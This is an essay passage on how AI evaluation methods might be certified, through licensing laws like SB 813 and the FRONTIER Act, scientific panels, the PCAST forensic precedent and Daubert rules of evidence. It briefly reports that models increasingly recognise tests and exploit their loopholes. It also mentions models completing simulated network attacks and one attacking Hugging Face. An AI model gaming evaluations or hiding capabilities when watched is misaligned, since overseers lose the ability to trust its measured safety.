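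Earlier versions of the bill went further. In one, the state's Attorney General would have designated private bodies for three-year terms if their plans ensured acceptable mitigation of risk. In the June 2026 version, a seven-member state commission would have written separate standards for minimum compliance and advanced safety, and independent experts could have submitted advanced standards for it to evaluate. This version came closer to certifying methods than anything in the final law. The legislature dropped the commission, and the agency must now look for existing standards to draw on, most of which prescribe a process instead of a level of performance.

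The legislature also narrowed what auditors examine. An earlier draft defined a covered audit as checking whether an AI system meets minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final definition refers to the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had run its hacking evaluation on schedule and kept the records, without assessing whether the evaluation was valid.

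From 1 January 2029, the companion law, AB 1405, will prohibit anyone from selling a covered audit without registering. The official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists rules on conflicts of interest, a signed statement with each report, whistleblower protection, and removal from the register for violations, but mentions no review of audit methods. The register should help clients identify an auditor and report misconduct, but a firm could obey all these rules and still use a worthless test.

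The Illinois law does not assign anyone to decide which auditors are competent, so the developer will probably decide when it hires one, and in choosing an auditor it will also choose the audit methods. Objections to those methods would arise only afterwards, perhaps in a dispute over whether the developer had complied.

Connecticut's pilot follows the original idea more closely, since the state sets the standards for risk and the verifiers work out how to assess systems against them. The pilot allows up to five verifiers, so the state could also test inexpensively how much a verdict depends on the verifier by giving every verifier the same AI system and comparing their conclusions. Virginia has been more cautious and has asked its Technology and Science Commission to study whether IVOs would be useful at all.

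Ohio's bill would have the Attorney General's office judge rigour, although that office is better suited to checking independence than experimental design. The bill would, however, let the Attorney General revoke a licence if the verifier's methods became obsolete, an important safeguard missing from California's list of reasons for suspension.

### The federal test of adequacy

The federal proposal changed considerably within two months. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft released in June 2026, would have put CAISI in charge of licensing, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. CAISI would also have evaluated AI systems itself and written voluntary standards. The draft authorised $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 and allowed CAISI to pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale.

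In July Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would put a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, in charge of licensing. The bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan) doesn't mention CAISI, the $100 million or the special pay, although Kalkar and colleagues report that the bill asks CAISI to develop evaluation frameworks and standards. They still listed the bill as introduced in October 2026.

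The FRONTIER Act would require the most demanding review of methods of any of these laws and bills. An applicant would submit a plan covering its benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies, its procedure for prescribing corrective action, its staff's qualifications, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks would advise on granting and revoking licences.

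The plan must be adequate to ensure that the models the verifier assesses achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

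Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $10 billion a year, and the catastrophe in question would cost $500 billion. On a simple reading of the bill, the benefits outweigh the risk only if the yearly probability of the catastrophe is below

10 ÷ 500 = 2%.

A verifier would have to distinguish a model with a 1% risk of catastrophe from one with a 3% risk, although such a catastrophe may never have happened. Doing this from a safety record would take a long time. If the true probability were 2% a year, it would take 149 years for the chance of having seen no catastrophe to fall below 5% (0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 4.9%). Observing 149 comparable models would shorten this to one year, but no developer has that many.

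A verifier would therefore have to estimate the probability from evidence such as capability tests, safeguards and the behaviour of likely attackers. A test of whether a model can take over a simulated network is one input to that estimate. The Under Secretary would find it difficult to conclude that any such test was adequate to "ensure" the result the bill demands. A strict reading of the standard would exclude every applicant, while a loose reading would let the Under Secretary approve almost any serious plan without asking how often a method gives the wrong answer.

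The Under Secretary could narrow that discretion through the regulations on minimum requirements for assessments, which the bill requires within 180 days of enactment, after public notice and comment. Those regulations could include a stated error rate, a budget for elicitation and evidence of validity for each claim, but the bill doesn't require any of these.

Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a licensed verifier. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in such spending would need a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own safety framework. The auditor would need "demonstrated competence" and no financial ties to the developer, but not a licence. Like the Illinois audit, the federal audit would therefore leave open who decides whether the auditor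 is competent.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary had published methods relevant to a finding of such risk, the department would have to apply them and attach the results. Once the Secretary published such methods, the government could rely on them instead of the verifiers' methods for the most serious decision in the bill. Verifiers would then have a strong reason to copy them, and the Secretary might become the main certifier of methods without any formal power to certify them.

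If Congress passed it, the bill would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers related to outside auditing and independent verification. The sponsors' summary lists Illinois's SB 315 as one of the laws the bill is meant to address. California's SB 813 would have a better chance of surviving because it puts no duty on developers.

### The White House accord

Meanwhile, the companies have agreed to a weaker arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face no legal penalty. Kalkar and colleagues say the accord endorses self-regulation and risks lowering the standing of IVOs.

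Without a licensing office, a company can choose its auditor and accept whatever methods the auditor proposes. Buyers and journalists may not distinguish an unlicensed auditor's report from a licensed verifier's, so auditors would have less reason to seek a licence in states where licensing is voluntary. Anthropic, for example, has formed a partnership with the consultancy Accenture to provide evaluators who work inside Anthropic. These evaluators may get better access than outsiders could, but no public body has to approve their methods before Anthropic relies on them.

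### Dividing up the certifier's work

Kalkar and colleagues would separate standard-setting from validation and give other parts of the certifier's work to further institutions. Their paper covers ordinary products as well as the most advanced models, and uses an AI tutor for schools as an example. A verifier with designated competence in both AI and education would evaluate the tutor, using methods that other bodies had examined.

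| Body | Its job | Example or precedent in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Standards-setting body | Defines minimum requirements and approved methods | ISO/IEC |
| Validation institution | Runs studies to test whether methods work | NIST, an academic laboratory |
| Designation and oversight body | Admits verifiers and inspects their work | A government agency, or a non-profit such as ABET, which accredits engineering degrees |
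| Certification body | Certifies individual evaluators | The International Association of Privacy Professionals |
| Arbitration authority | Settles disputes over access to information | None named |

The verifier would have to present evidence that its methods suit the question. The designation body would decide whether that evidence was sufficient, partly by inspecting the verifier's work, which would make it the closest thing to a certifier in the scheme. It would approve verifiers for defined kinds of work, so a firm approved to evaluate AI classroom tutors could not automatically test models for hacking skills. It would not conduct evaluations, because that would create a conflict of interest.

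Several of the paper's smaller proposals would improve any licensing scheme. Before testing, verifiers would file a plan that states the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence needed to reach a conclusion, and they would have to justify later changes. This would make it harder to adjust a threshold after seeing the score. Verifiers would also have to disclose when no validated method exists for a question. "Insufficient evidence" would be a legitimate finding, so a developer could not pass by withholding information.

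After evaluations, the designation body would inspect a mix of random cases, high-stakes cases and cases that had drawn credible complaints. It would classify each as accepted, accepted with corrections, or materially deficient. A verifier whose conclusions lacked support would have to repeat the analysis or do more testing at its own expense. This process would follow the example of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the work of American financial auditors.

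The weakness of this division is that nobody has final authority over a method. A validation institution might publish a study showing that a hacking test misses dangerous models while the test is still on the standards body's approved list. The arbitration authority handles access to information, and a separate panel of verifiers reviews contested findings, but neither is responsible for deciding whether the test should stay in use. If a company contested its result by arguing that the test was flawed, the panel might end up making that decision anyway, and its members might use the same test in their own businesses.

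The paper also allows a standards-setting body to act as a validation institution, so one organisation could approve a method and then supply the evidence for it. A stricter version would assign these roles to separate organisations and let one of them, or the designation body, withdraw a method from every verifier at once.

Because most of these institutions don't exist yet, Kalkar and colleagues propose first checking what can already be checked, such as expertise and quality management. Verifiers would be required to use validated methods as those methods emerged. This is sensible for a young field, but during the first stage verifiers would decide for themselves which methods were good enough. All four authors are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and their organisations could benefit if such a system grew.

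### Shopping for a verifier

When licensed firms use different methods, a developer can choose among them, which would give the firms a commercial reason to be quick, cheap and lenient. Kalkar and colleagues cite Scholl's account of credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could go to another.

Developers could gain from shopping even if every verifier were honest. Under a law with a threshold of five completions in ten attempts, a model with a true completion rate of 60% would escape the duty by chance about 17% of the time. If the developer could try five verifiers, the most that Connecticut's pilot allows, the chance that at least one would report a score below the line is

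1 − 0.83⁵ ≈ 60%.

A rule that every result must reach the regulator would remove most of this advantage. The FRONTIER Act has such a rule, requiring a verifier to send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. But a developer could also compare verifiers' test plans before any test took place. One verifier might allow 100 million tokens per attempt and another 2.5 million, and the developer could learn this from the plans or by asking each firm, then hire the second. Neither firm would have done anything dishonest. To prevent this, the licensing office would have to set a minimum budget, taking back some of the choice the scheme gave verifiers.

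Supporters of licensing can reply that a verifier with lenient methods would lose its licence. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence if a verifier departed from its plan in a way that materially impaired its work, if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable levels of protection. A verifier could avoid revocation on the last ground by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure occurred because the developer ignored the recommendation. This exception gives verifiers a reason to report problems, which partly offsets the commercial pressure to overlook them.

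The threat works only if someone discovers the leniency. A restaurant inspector who passes dirty kitchens is soon found out because customers get sick. But a verifier that passes dangerous models might go years without a catastrophe, because few people try to misuse the models or other safeguards hold. In the meantime, it would be cheaper than its rivals and might win most of the business.

Revoking a licence could also be awkward for the Under Secretary, who would have to admit to having approved a method that failed. There may also be few replacements, because evaluation organisations are scarce and not all of them could examine the most advanced models. If only two had licences, revoking one would leave the other with a monopoly. The bill asks the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of verifiers, their capacity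 and their independence. Those reports would show whether the remaining verifiers could replace one that lost its licence.

The bill also weakens lawsuits, the main alternative to revocation. A verifier that was licensed when it made its assessment would be immune from claims over a resulting catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Following the regulations would be a complete defence to that charge. Immunity may be necessary to persuade firms to assess models that could cause billions of dollars in damage. But it also means that nobody could sue a verifier for relying on a poor method that the Under Secretary had approved, which makes careful approval more important.

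### Judging a method without running it

California's licensing office is part of a general administrative agency, and SB 813 gives it no right of access to developers' models, so it will have to judge methods mainly from documents. Without running a test, a statistician could still see that ten attempts are too few to settle a result near a 50% threshold, and a reviewer with complete transcripts could work out why Mythos Preview had failed Cooling Tower.

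Weak elicitation is much harder to detect from documents. If a verifier reports that a model completed an attack in 20% of attempts, the documents will show which prompts and tools the verifier used but not what a better team would have achieved. If the true figure was nearer 60%, the office might find out only by hiring a better team or having one on its staff.

Testing an evaluation method is expensive. METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, used about $400,000 in model credits, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI supplied the credits for free. Investigating an incident is different from reviewing a method, but the figure gives a sense of scale. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) records the California agency's estimate that an earlier version of the auditor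 scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. At $400,000 each, 12 to 25 reviews would use up that budget before the agency paid any staff. The $100 million a year in the June federal draft would pay for 250.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could order a new assessment at any time, including one by a different licensed firm, to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings. If the two firms disagreed widely about the same model, the office would know that at least one method was unreliable or unsuitable, but it would need its own technical staff to tell which. Agreement would be weaker evidence of sound methods if both firms had borrowed the same tasks or underestimated the model in the same way.

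The office could also require applicants to take a proficiency test on a public model, and reject any whose methods missed known abilities. In the United States, CAISI is the obvious candidate to produce the reference value. Under the June draft, CAISI would have done this for its own licensing decisions, while also writing the guidelines and evaluating the same kinds of model as the firms it licensed. The July bill separates the licensing office from the evaluators, which removes a conflict of interest but leaves the Under Secretary dependent on the evaluators' help. Both CAISI and the Under Secretary would belong to the Commerce Department, so it would be easy to formally require the Under Secretary to have CAISI try out each applicant's methods.

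## Independent scientific panels as certifiers

A licensing office that can't run tests itself needs advice from people who can judge them. It could ask a scientific panel, a group of experts appointed by a government or international body to weigh evidence and publish conclusions. Most panel members work elsewhere. A panel could also certify a method itself after examining the evidence for it.

Panel members have little to gain from approving a method. A professor of statistics on a panel earns the same salary whether the method passes or fails, whereas private verifiers earn fees from the developers they assess, and safety institutes often wrote the test under review. Governments can also choose members purely for expertise, and can bring in a virologist for a biology test without hiring one permanently on a civil service salary. If the panel publishes its reasoning, other scientists can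 check it.

A panel can also conclude that no adequate method exists. If it rejected every available test for manipulation, it would still have done its job, and legislators would learn that a duty triggered by such a test was premature. By contrast, a standards committee that never agreed on a text would have failed, and a licensing office that rejected every applicant would have no scheme to run.

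### Three panels on AI

Governments have set up three prominent expert panels on AI. The oldest, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, produces the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UN General Assembly created another in August 2025, and a third advises the European Commission's AI Office.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU scientific panel |
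|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Synthesise evidence on general-purpose AI and its risks | Synthesise research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Support enforcement of the AI Act, mainly for general-purpose models |
| Appointment | Over 30 countries and international bodies nominate advisers; a separate team writes | Secretary-General recommends 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them for three years | Commission appoints up to 60 members for renewable two-year terms |
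| Conflict rules | Lists the writers' affiliations | Members disclose all conflicts, before and after appointment | No job or contract with an AI provider that could affect independence; public declarations of interest |
| Output | A report about once a year | One report a year, with thematic briefs | Advice, opinions and qualified alerts |
| Legal effect | None | None | The AI Office must decide whether to act on an alert |

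The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt many current evaluations. Models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Companies and governments rely partly on benchmarks and other evaluations for important release decisions, but shortcomings in how benchmarks are built and run make their validity hard to judge. Some researchers also question whether red-teaming results are reproducible.

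These conclusions concern the field as a whole, so a regulator couldn't use them to decide whether a particular hacking test was fit to trigger a safeguard duty. The report also makes no specific policy recommendations. The nominated advisers give only technical feedback, and the writers have full discretion over the content. AISI and Mila, a Canadian research institute with which Bengio is affiliated, provide the secretariat. This arrangement works for a review of published research, but it would be awkward if the panel had to rule on a test that AISI had written.

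The UN panel has stricter formal rules. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits the panel to two members of any one nationality or affiliation and excludes UN employees. It calls for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which would make it hard for the panel to declare a method unfit for a legal duty. The resolution also encourages voluntary contributions from private companies, among others, so an AI company could help fund the panel, though contributions must be public. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel when it reviews its wider digital agreement at its eighty-second session.

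The EU panel comes closest to being a certifier. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel's tasks include helping to develop tools and methods, such as benchmarks, for evaluating general-purpose models. The panel can also send the AI Office a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission can then demand information, evaluate the model or request corrective measures. It may also designate the model as having systemic risk, which triggers the Article 55 duties.

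The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the scientific panel issues alerts. At least half the members plus one, currently 31 of 60, must vote for an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act, and it can restart that period by asking for more information. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain documents from a provider, but a third of the members must agree first and the AI Office may refuse.

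The panel also depends on the AI Office in less obvious ways. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, jointly provide its secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. Experts are paid for tasks the AI Office requests. They can claim travel expenses for alerts they prepare on their own initiative, but the regulation provides no fee for that work. If the panel wanted to tell the AI Office that the Office's preferred test was invalid, some members would probably have to do the work unpaid.

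None of the three panels has the job of approving individual evaluation methods. The EU panel would need the fewest changes to take it on. The Commission still has to adopt detailed rules on how the AI Office evaluates models, and these could require the office to obtain the panel's published opinion on a method before relying on it. Each request would state the method, the legal purpose and the error rate the law allows. The panel could find the method fit, fit within limits or unfit, or find the evidence insufficient, and the AI Office would have to publish its reasons if it departed from the opinion. The panel's existing tasks include developing methods, so members who had helped to develop one would have to stay out of the decision on it. The panel would also need the power to reopen an opinion without a request.

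### How a panel judged forensic methods

The best precedent comes from criminal justice. In 2015 President Obama asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of leading scientists and engineers, what more could be done to ensure that forensic evidence was valid. By then DNA testing had exonerated 342 defendants, many of them convicted partly on faulty testimony about hair, bullets or bite marks. In 2002 the FBI had used DNA to recheck 80 pairs of hairs that its examiners had judged indistinguishable under the microscope, and found that 9 pairs came from different people.

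PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) examined methods that compare a sample from a crime scene with one from a known source. A working group of six PCAST members led the study, with advice from judges, lawyers and two statisticians, and reviewed more than 2,000 papers. The report separated two questions often conflated in earlier debates. "Foundational validity" concerns whether a method can work in principle, and "validity as applied" concerns whether a particular examiner used it properly in a particular case. Assessing the first resembles certifying an evaluation method, while assessing the second resembles checking the laboratory that runs it.

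Foundational validity requires tests by more than one group, under conditions that suit the method's intended use. The tests must show that the method is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that are "appropriate to the intended application". An objective method, in which the examiner uses little or no judgment, can be checked one step at a time. A subjective method needs a "black-box study", in which many examiners work through many problems with known answers and the researchers count the mistakes.

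PCAST argued that experience, professional consensus, accreditation, written protocols and proficiency testing are useful but cannot establish that a method is valid. This is a direct objection to leaving certification to accreditors or standards committees.

The verdicts on the three best-known disciplines depended mainly on false positives, in which an examiner wrongly matches samples from different sources. The figure after "possibly" in the table is the upper confidence bound, roughly the highest rate compatible with the study.

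| Discipline | Evidence | False-positive rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints | Studies by the FBI and another crime laboratory | FBI: 1 in 604, possibly 1 in 306. Other laboratory: 1 in 24, possibly 1 in 18 | Valid, but experts must report the error rates |
| Firearms | One properly designed black-box study | 1 in 66, possibly 1 in 46 | Validity not yet established |
| Bite marks | No properly designed black-box study | Typically above 10% in the flawed studies available | Far from valid, with poor prospects |

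The firearms verdict is the most instructive of these. Firearms examiners had claimed near-perfect accuracy, based partly on studies in which the correct gun was always among the options. Examiners could do well by elimination, and PCAST found that these studies had underestimated error rates more than a hundredfold. The one sound study, by the Ames Laboratory, a US national laboratory, gave an error rate that some courts might have found acceptable. PCAST still withheld approval because nobody had reproduced the result.

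The evidence suggested that bite-mark examiners couldn't even agree on whether an injury was a human bite. PCAST advised the government not to spend significant money trying to rescue the method, which a committee of those examiners would probably not have done.

PCAST also recommended that NIST continue the work by assessing forensic methods every year, with advice from scientists outside forensic science and a proposed extra budget of $4 million. NIST was to have no regulatory responsibilities in the field, so that it would have no stake in the results. A second committee, of measurement specialists and statisticians, would publicly approve or reject every forensic standard before it went forward. Europe could give its AI panel a similar veto over the evaluation standards that CEN and CENELEC write.

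### What prosecutors and courts did with the verdicts

The Department of Justice objected on the day the report was published, 20 September 2016, claiming that PCAST had overlooked many published studies that seemed to meet PCAST's criteria. The Intercept's *FBI and DOJ Vow to Continue Using Junk Science* (2016) reported that Attorney General Loretta Lynch stood by the existing legal rules on forensic evidence. In November the National District Attorneys Association (2016), which represents 2,500 elected and appointed prosecutors, wrote to Obama objecting to the report's logic.

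PCAST asked its critics to name the missing studies. Twenty-six parties responded in writing, citing more than 400 papers, most of which PCAST had already reviewed. According to PCAST's addendum (2017), the Department of Justice eventually said in late December that it had no further studies to offer. In the addendum, PCAST kept its verdicts on bite marks, footwear, hair and firearms, and explained that scientific validity should require at least two properly designed studies.

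In January 2021, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Publishes Statement* argued that science recognises no single way to validate a method, and that no single error rate applies to every laboratory, examiner or case. The second point has some force, because the upper bounds on fingerprint error rates, 1 in 306 and 1 in 18, differ by a factor of 17 for nominally the same method. But that variation is a reason to measure error rates in more laboratories, and a jury is better off hearing a range than no figure. According to the Innocence Project's *Scientists Join the Call to Retract Flawed Department of Justice Statement* (2021), the Union of Concerned Scientists and the legal group Democracy Forward urged the department to withdraw the statement.

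Amie Ely, of the National Association of Attorneys General, had pointed out at the start that the PCAST report did not bind prosecutors or courts. Judges could still choose to use it, and in one early case, *Murray*, a concurring judge in the District of Columbia's Court of Appeals praised it as an aid to courts, according to LLRX's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology Casts Doubt* (2017). The Justice Department acknowledged in a 2021 announcement, reprinted by HSToday, that several courts had relied on the report to limit firearms testimony.

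By early 2018, about a decade of challenges to firearms evidence had, with one notable exception, led only to occasional limits on how certain an expert could sound, rather than to exclusion of the testimony. Barry Pollack, then president of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, had told Reason that judges would refuse to admit forensic evidence if the department ignored the recommendations. His prediction proved too optimistic for firearms evidence, at least in the early years.

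The PCAST panel was only advisory, but its report has had a lasting effect on what lawyers argue about, even where it didn't change the result. The US National Institute of Justice maintains a database of rulings made since 2016, *Post-PCAST Court Decisions Assessing the Admissibility of Forensic Science Evidence*. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for judges, includes PCAST among the reviews that litigants cite most often.

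### Applying the forensic criteria to AI

PCAST's division between objective and subjective methods is useful for AI evaluations, many of which combine the two. A script that checks whether a model has captured a file on a simulated network is objective. Elicitation depends on the tester's skill and judgment, so a panel that followed PCAST would require a black-box study of the whole procedure. In such a study, several teams would test models whose abilities the organisers already knew, and the panel would look at how often each team reached the wrong conclusion.

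Such a study would need a fair number of models, because even if the teams made no mistakes, it would take 59 independent trials to show with 95% confidence that the error rate was below 5% (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.9%). Developers could supply models with deliberately hidden abilities, but this has the same drawback as in proficiency testing. Studies of this kind are easier in firearms research, because researchers can fire the guns themselves and know which gun fired each bullet.

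The simulated network attack with ten attempts would fail PCAST's criteria as a way to sort models near a 50% threshold. A model with a true completion rate of 60% would complete fewer than five attempts about one time in six. A panel would have to publish that error rate and compare it with the rate the law allows. The panel could still approve the protocol for models far from the threshold, once a second group had reproduced the results.

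### Slow reports, no laboratory and part-time members

The International AI Safety Report comes out yearly, and the UN panel must also publish once a year, which is too slow for certification. Planning for the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report ran from February to July 2025, and the report appeared in February 2026. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack.

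But most of that time goes on covering the whole field and collecting comments from dozens of countries and organisations. A panel that judged one method for one purpose would have much less to read. PCAST finished its addendum, which dealt with 26 responses and more than 400 papers, less than four months after publishing its original report. It had already agreed on its criteria, which is the slow part and only needs doing once. A leading laboratory still releases about two models in four months, so the panel would have to certify methods that remain valid for new models, and state in advance what would invalidate each approval.

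The lack of a laboratory is harder to get around. PCAST ran no experiments. It could judge fingerprint analysis because the FBI and others had already studied it, but it found no adequate studies of footwear or bite mark analysis. An AI panel would find few black-box studies of elicitation, so at first it might have to answer "insufficient evidence" to nearly every question. That answer would be honest, but it would frustrate a regulator with a deadline.

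A panel's answer can at least specify what is missing. After the firearms verdict, anyone seeking approval knew they needed a second study of the same kind as Ames's. A panel with a budget could commission such a study from a university or safety institute. It would then have to ensure that AISI did not both write a test and supply the evidence for it. The EU panel could get help from the Joint Research Centre, but panel members would need to see complete transcripts. At present, the AI Office decides whether to request documents for them from a provider.

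Members' time is also limited. For each task, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur and two contributors from the EU panel. If each member worked on only one task at a time, the panel could handle 20 tasks at once. Members also have to help national authorities, advise on classifying models and consider alerts. The best specialists in hacking evaluations would soon be in demand for every hacking case. Full-time staff to prepare the files would help, provided that the panel rather than the AI Office directed them.

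Part-time members who keep their university posts don't depend on the panel for a living, so they can more easily resign or dissent. But part-time service also allows conflicts of interest. When the full PCAST council reviewed and approved its forensic report in 2016, its members included Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet had no obvious stake in bite-mark analysis, but the same council could not have ruled credibly on a test for Google's models. The EU rules would exclude a serving executive, but they apply only during a member's term, so someone could leave an AI company one month and join the panel the next.

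### Government nominees and advice that nobody has to follow

Governments choose the members of all these panels, and some of those governments want their own AI companies to do well. When the General Assembly appointed the UN panel, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Commission appoints the EU panel, picks the members for each task, and can dismiss those who break the independence rules. It also runs the AI Office, whose methods the panel would judge.

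PCAST shows that a panel can contradict the government that appointed it. Obama appointed its members, and his own science adviser co-chaired it. The council still told him that methods his Justice Department used in court had no scientific foundation, and it repeated this after the department complained. It helped that the members' careers and reputations didn't depend on the White House. An AI panel would be even better protected from political pressure if national academies of science nominated some of its members and if terms were staggered, so that no single government could replace the whole panel at once.

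The Justice Department's reaction better shows what happens when a panel's findings aren't binding. Its prosecutors could ignore PCAST because no law required them to act on its findings. The report had the most effect where judges already had a legal duty to check that an expert's method was scientifically valid and needed help doing so. A panel on AI evaluations would need a similar link to a legal duty, such as a rule barring a regulator from imposing a requirement based on a method the panel has found unfit unless it publishes its reasons.

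Making the panel's verdict fully binding would go too far. A panel can estimate that a test would miss one dangerous model in six, but whether to accept that error rate is a political choice. Members would also face much heavier lobbying if a majority vote of 31 people could impose or remove a legal duty for every developer in Europe.

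## Courts as certifiers

Unlike a scientific panel, a judge can issue a binding ruling in a dispute. Judges don't need a new mandate to rule on an evaluation method, because such methods can come up in ordinary litigation.

An evaluation method could come before a court as expert evidence. Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital sues the developer. If the hospital's expert wants to cite the model's score on a simulated attack, the judge must decide whether the jury may hear about it. A developer can also ask a court to overturn a regulator's decision to fine it or require safeguards, on the ground that the test behind the decision was unsound.

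Negligence claims raise the question more broadly, since a court has to decide whether the developer took reasonable care, including in its testing before release. Following industry practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lost barges because their tugs lacked working radios that would have received storm warnings, although most owners had not yet adopted them. Judge Learned Hand, who wrote that opinion, later suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If 40 extra runs of a hacking test cost $50,000 and cut the chance of a $100 million loss by one in a thousand, they reduce the expected loss by $100,000, and a developer that skipped them looks careless. The jury would have to trust the test before it believed the one-in-a-thousand figure, so the two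 sides would still argue about the test's validity. Legislators can favour one side in that argument, as Connecticut does by giving verified companies some evidentiary support.

### The American test for expert evidence

For much of the twentieth century, American courts generally admitted novel scientific evidence only if specialists had accepted the method behind it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) ended that rule in federal courts. Two families had blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects, and the lower courts had rejected their experts' methods as not generally accepted. Under *Daubert*, the trial judge must first assess whether an expert's method is scientifically valid and applies to the facts in dispute. The judge may consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential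 error rate, and whether any standards control its use. General acceptance still counts, but it is not a precondition.

Lawyers call a method that passes this assessment "reliable". The Court explained that, for scientific evidence, reliability depends on validity, so a test that gives the same wrong answer every time is not reliable in the legal sense.

*Daubert* left open whether the judge's duty covered experts who rely mainly on skill and experience. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court decided that it did. An engineer had inspected a burst tyre by eye and touch, applied his own rule of thumb about the signs of underinflation, and blamed a defect. The trial judge excluded his opinion, and the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion. A red-teamer who testified from experience that a model would help a terrorist would face the same scrutiny.

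Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence (U.S. Code, *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses*, 2023), the party offering an expert must show the judge that the evidence "more likely than not" meets four requirements. Suppose a regulator sues a developer under the imaginary law that requires safeguards at a 50% completion rate. The regulator's expert watched the model complete AISI's simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts and wants to testify that the model succeeds at least half the time.

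| Requirement of Rule 702 | Applied to 6 completions in 10 attempts |
|---|---|
| The expert's knowledge will help the court to decide a disputed fact | It helps with a claim about weakly defended networks, but much less with one about a hospital that has a security team |
| The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data | Ten attempts show that the model can complete the attack, but not that its true rate is above 50% |
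| The principles and methods are reliable | *Daubert*'s factors point in different directions |
| The opinion reflects a reliable application of the method to the case | The expert must have tested the right checkpoint and must not overstate the result |

Testing is the easiest of *Daubert*'s factors to satisfy, because anyone with the model and the simulation can repeat the attempts. AISI published its results on its own website, which lets critics respond but is not peer review. The fixed budget of 100 million tokens per attempt is a standard controlling the test, although AISI chose that figure itself. General acceptance is weak because specialists haven't yet agreed on how to elicit a model's abilities.

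The error rate would probably cause the most trouble. A model whose true completion rate was just under 50% would still complete the attack in at least six of ten attempts about 38% of the time. That figure covers only chance, and nobody knows how much error poor elicitation adds. A careful judge would probably let the expert report the six completions but not claim that the model succeeds at least half the time. Some courts have limited firearms examiners' testimony in a similar way since the 2016 forensic science report.

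Admitting the score would not certify the method, because the judge or jury would still have to decide how much weight to give it. The civil standard of proof would then supply the rule for uncertain results that the legislature had left out. The regulator would have to show that the true completion rate was more likely than not to be at least 50%. If every completion rate is considered equally plausible beforehand, 6 successes in 10 make that about 73% likely, while 3 in 10 make it about 11% likely. Five successes would leave the odds even, so the regulator would need six. Under the rules based on a 95% interval, the regulator would need two successes with the cautious rule and nine with the lenient one. A threshold of six would wrongly catch a model with a true rate of 40% about 17% of the time, and miss one with a true rate of 60% about 37% of the time.

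### The stalled rule on AI-generated evidence

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, but a party can sometimes put a computer's output before a jury without one. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has tried to close this gap with a proposed Rule 707, which could affect AI evaluations in two ways. Many evaluators use a language model to grade the tested system's attempts at a task, and a party that offered those grades through a technician would have to meet Rule 702's requirements. Judges would also have to assess evaluations of AI systems that produce other kinds of evidence. For example, a party relying on facial recognition might cite tests showing that the software rarely makes mistakes, and the judge would have to decide whether those tests were sound.

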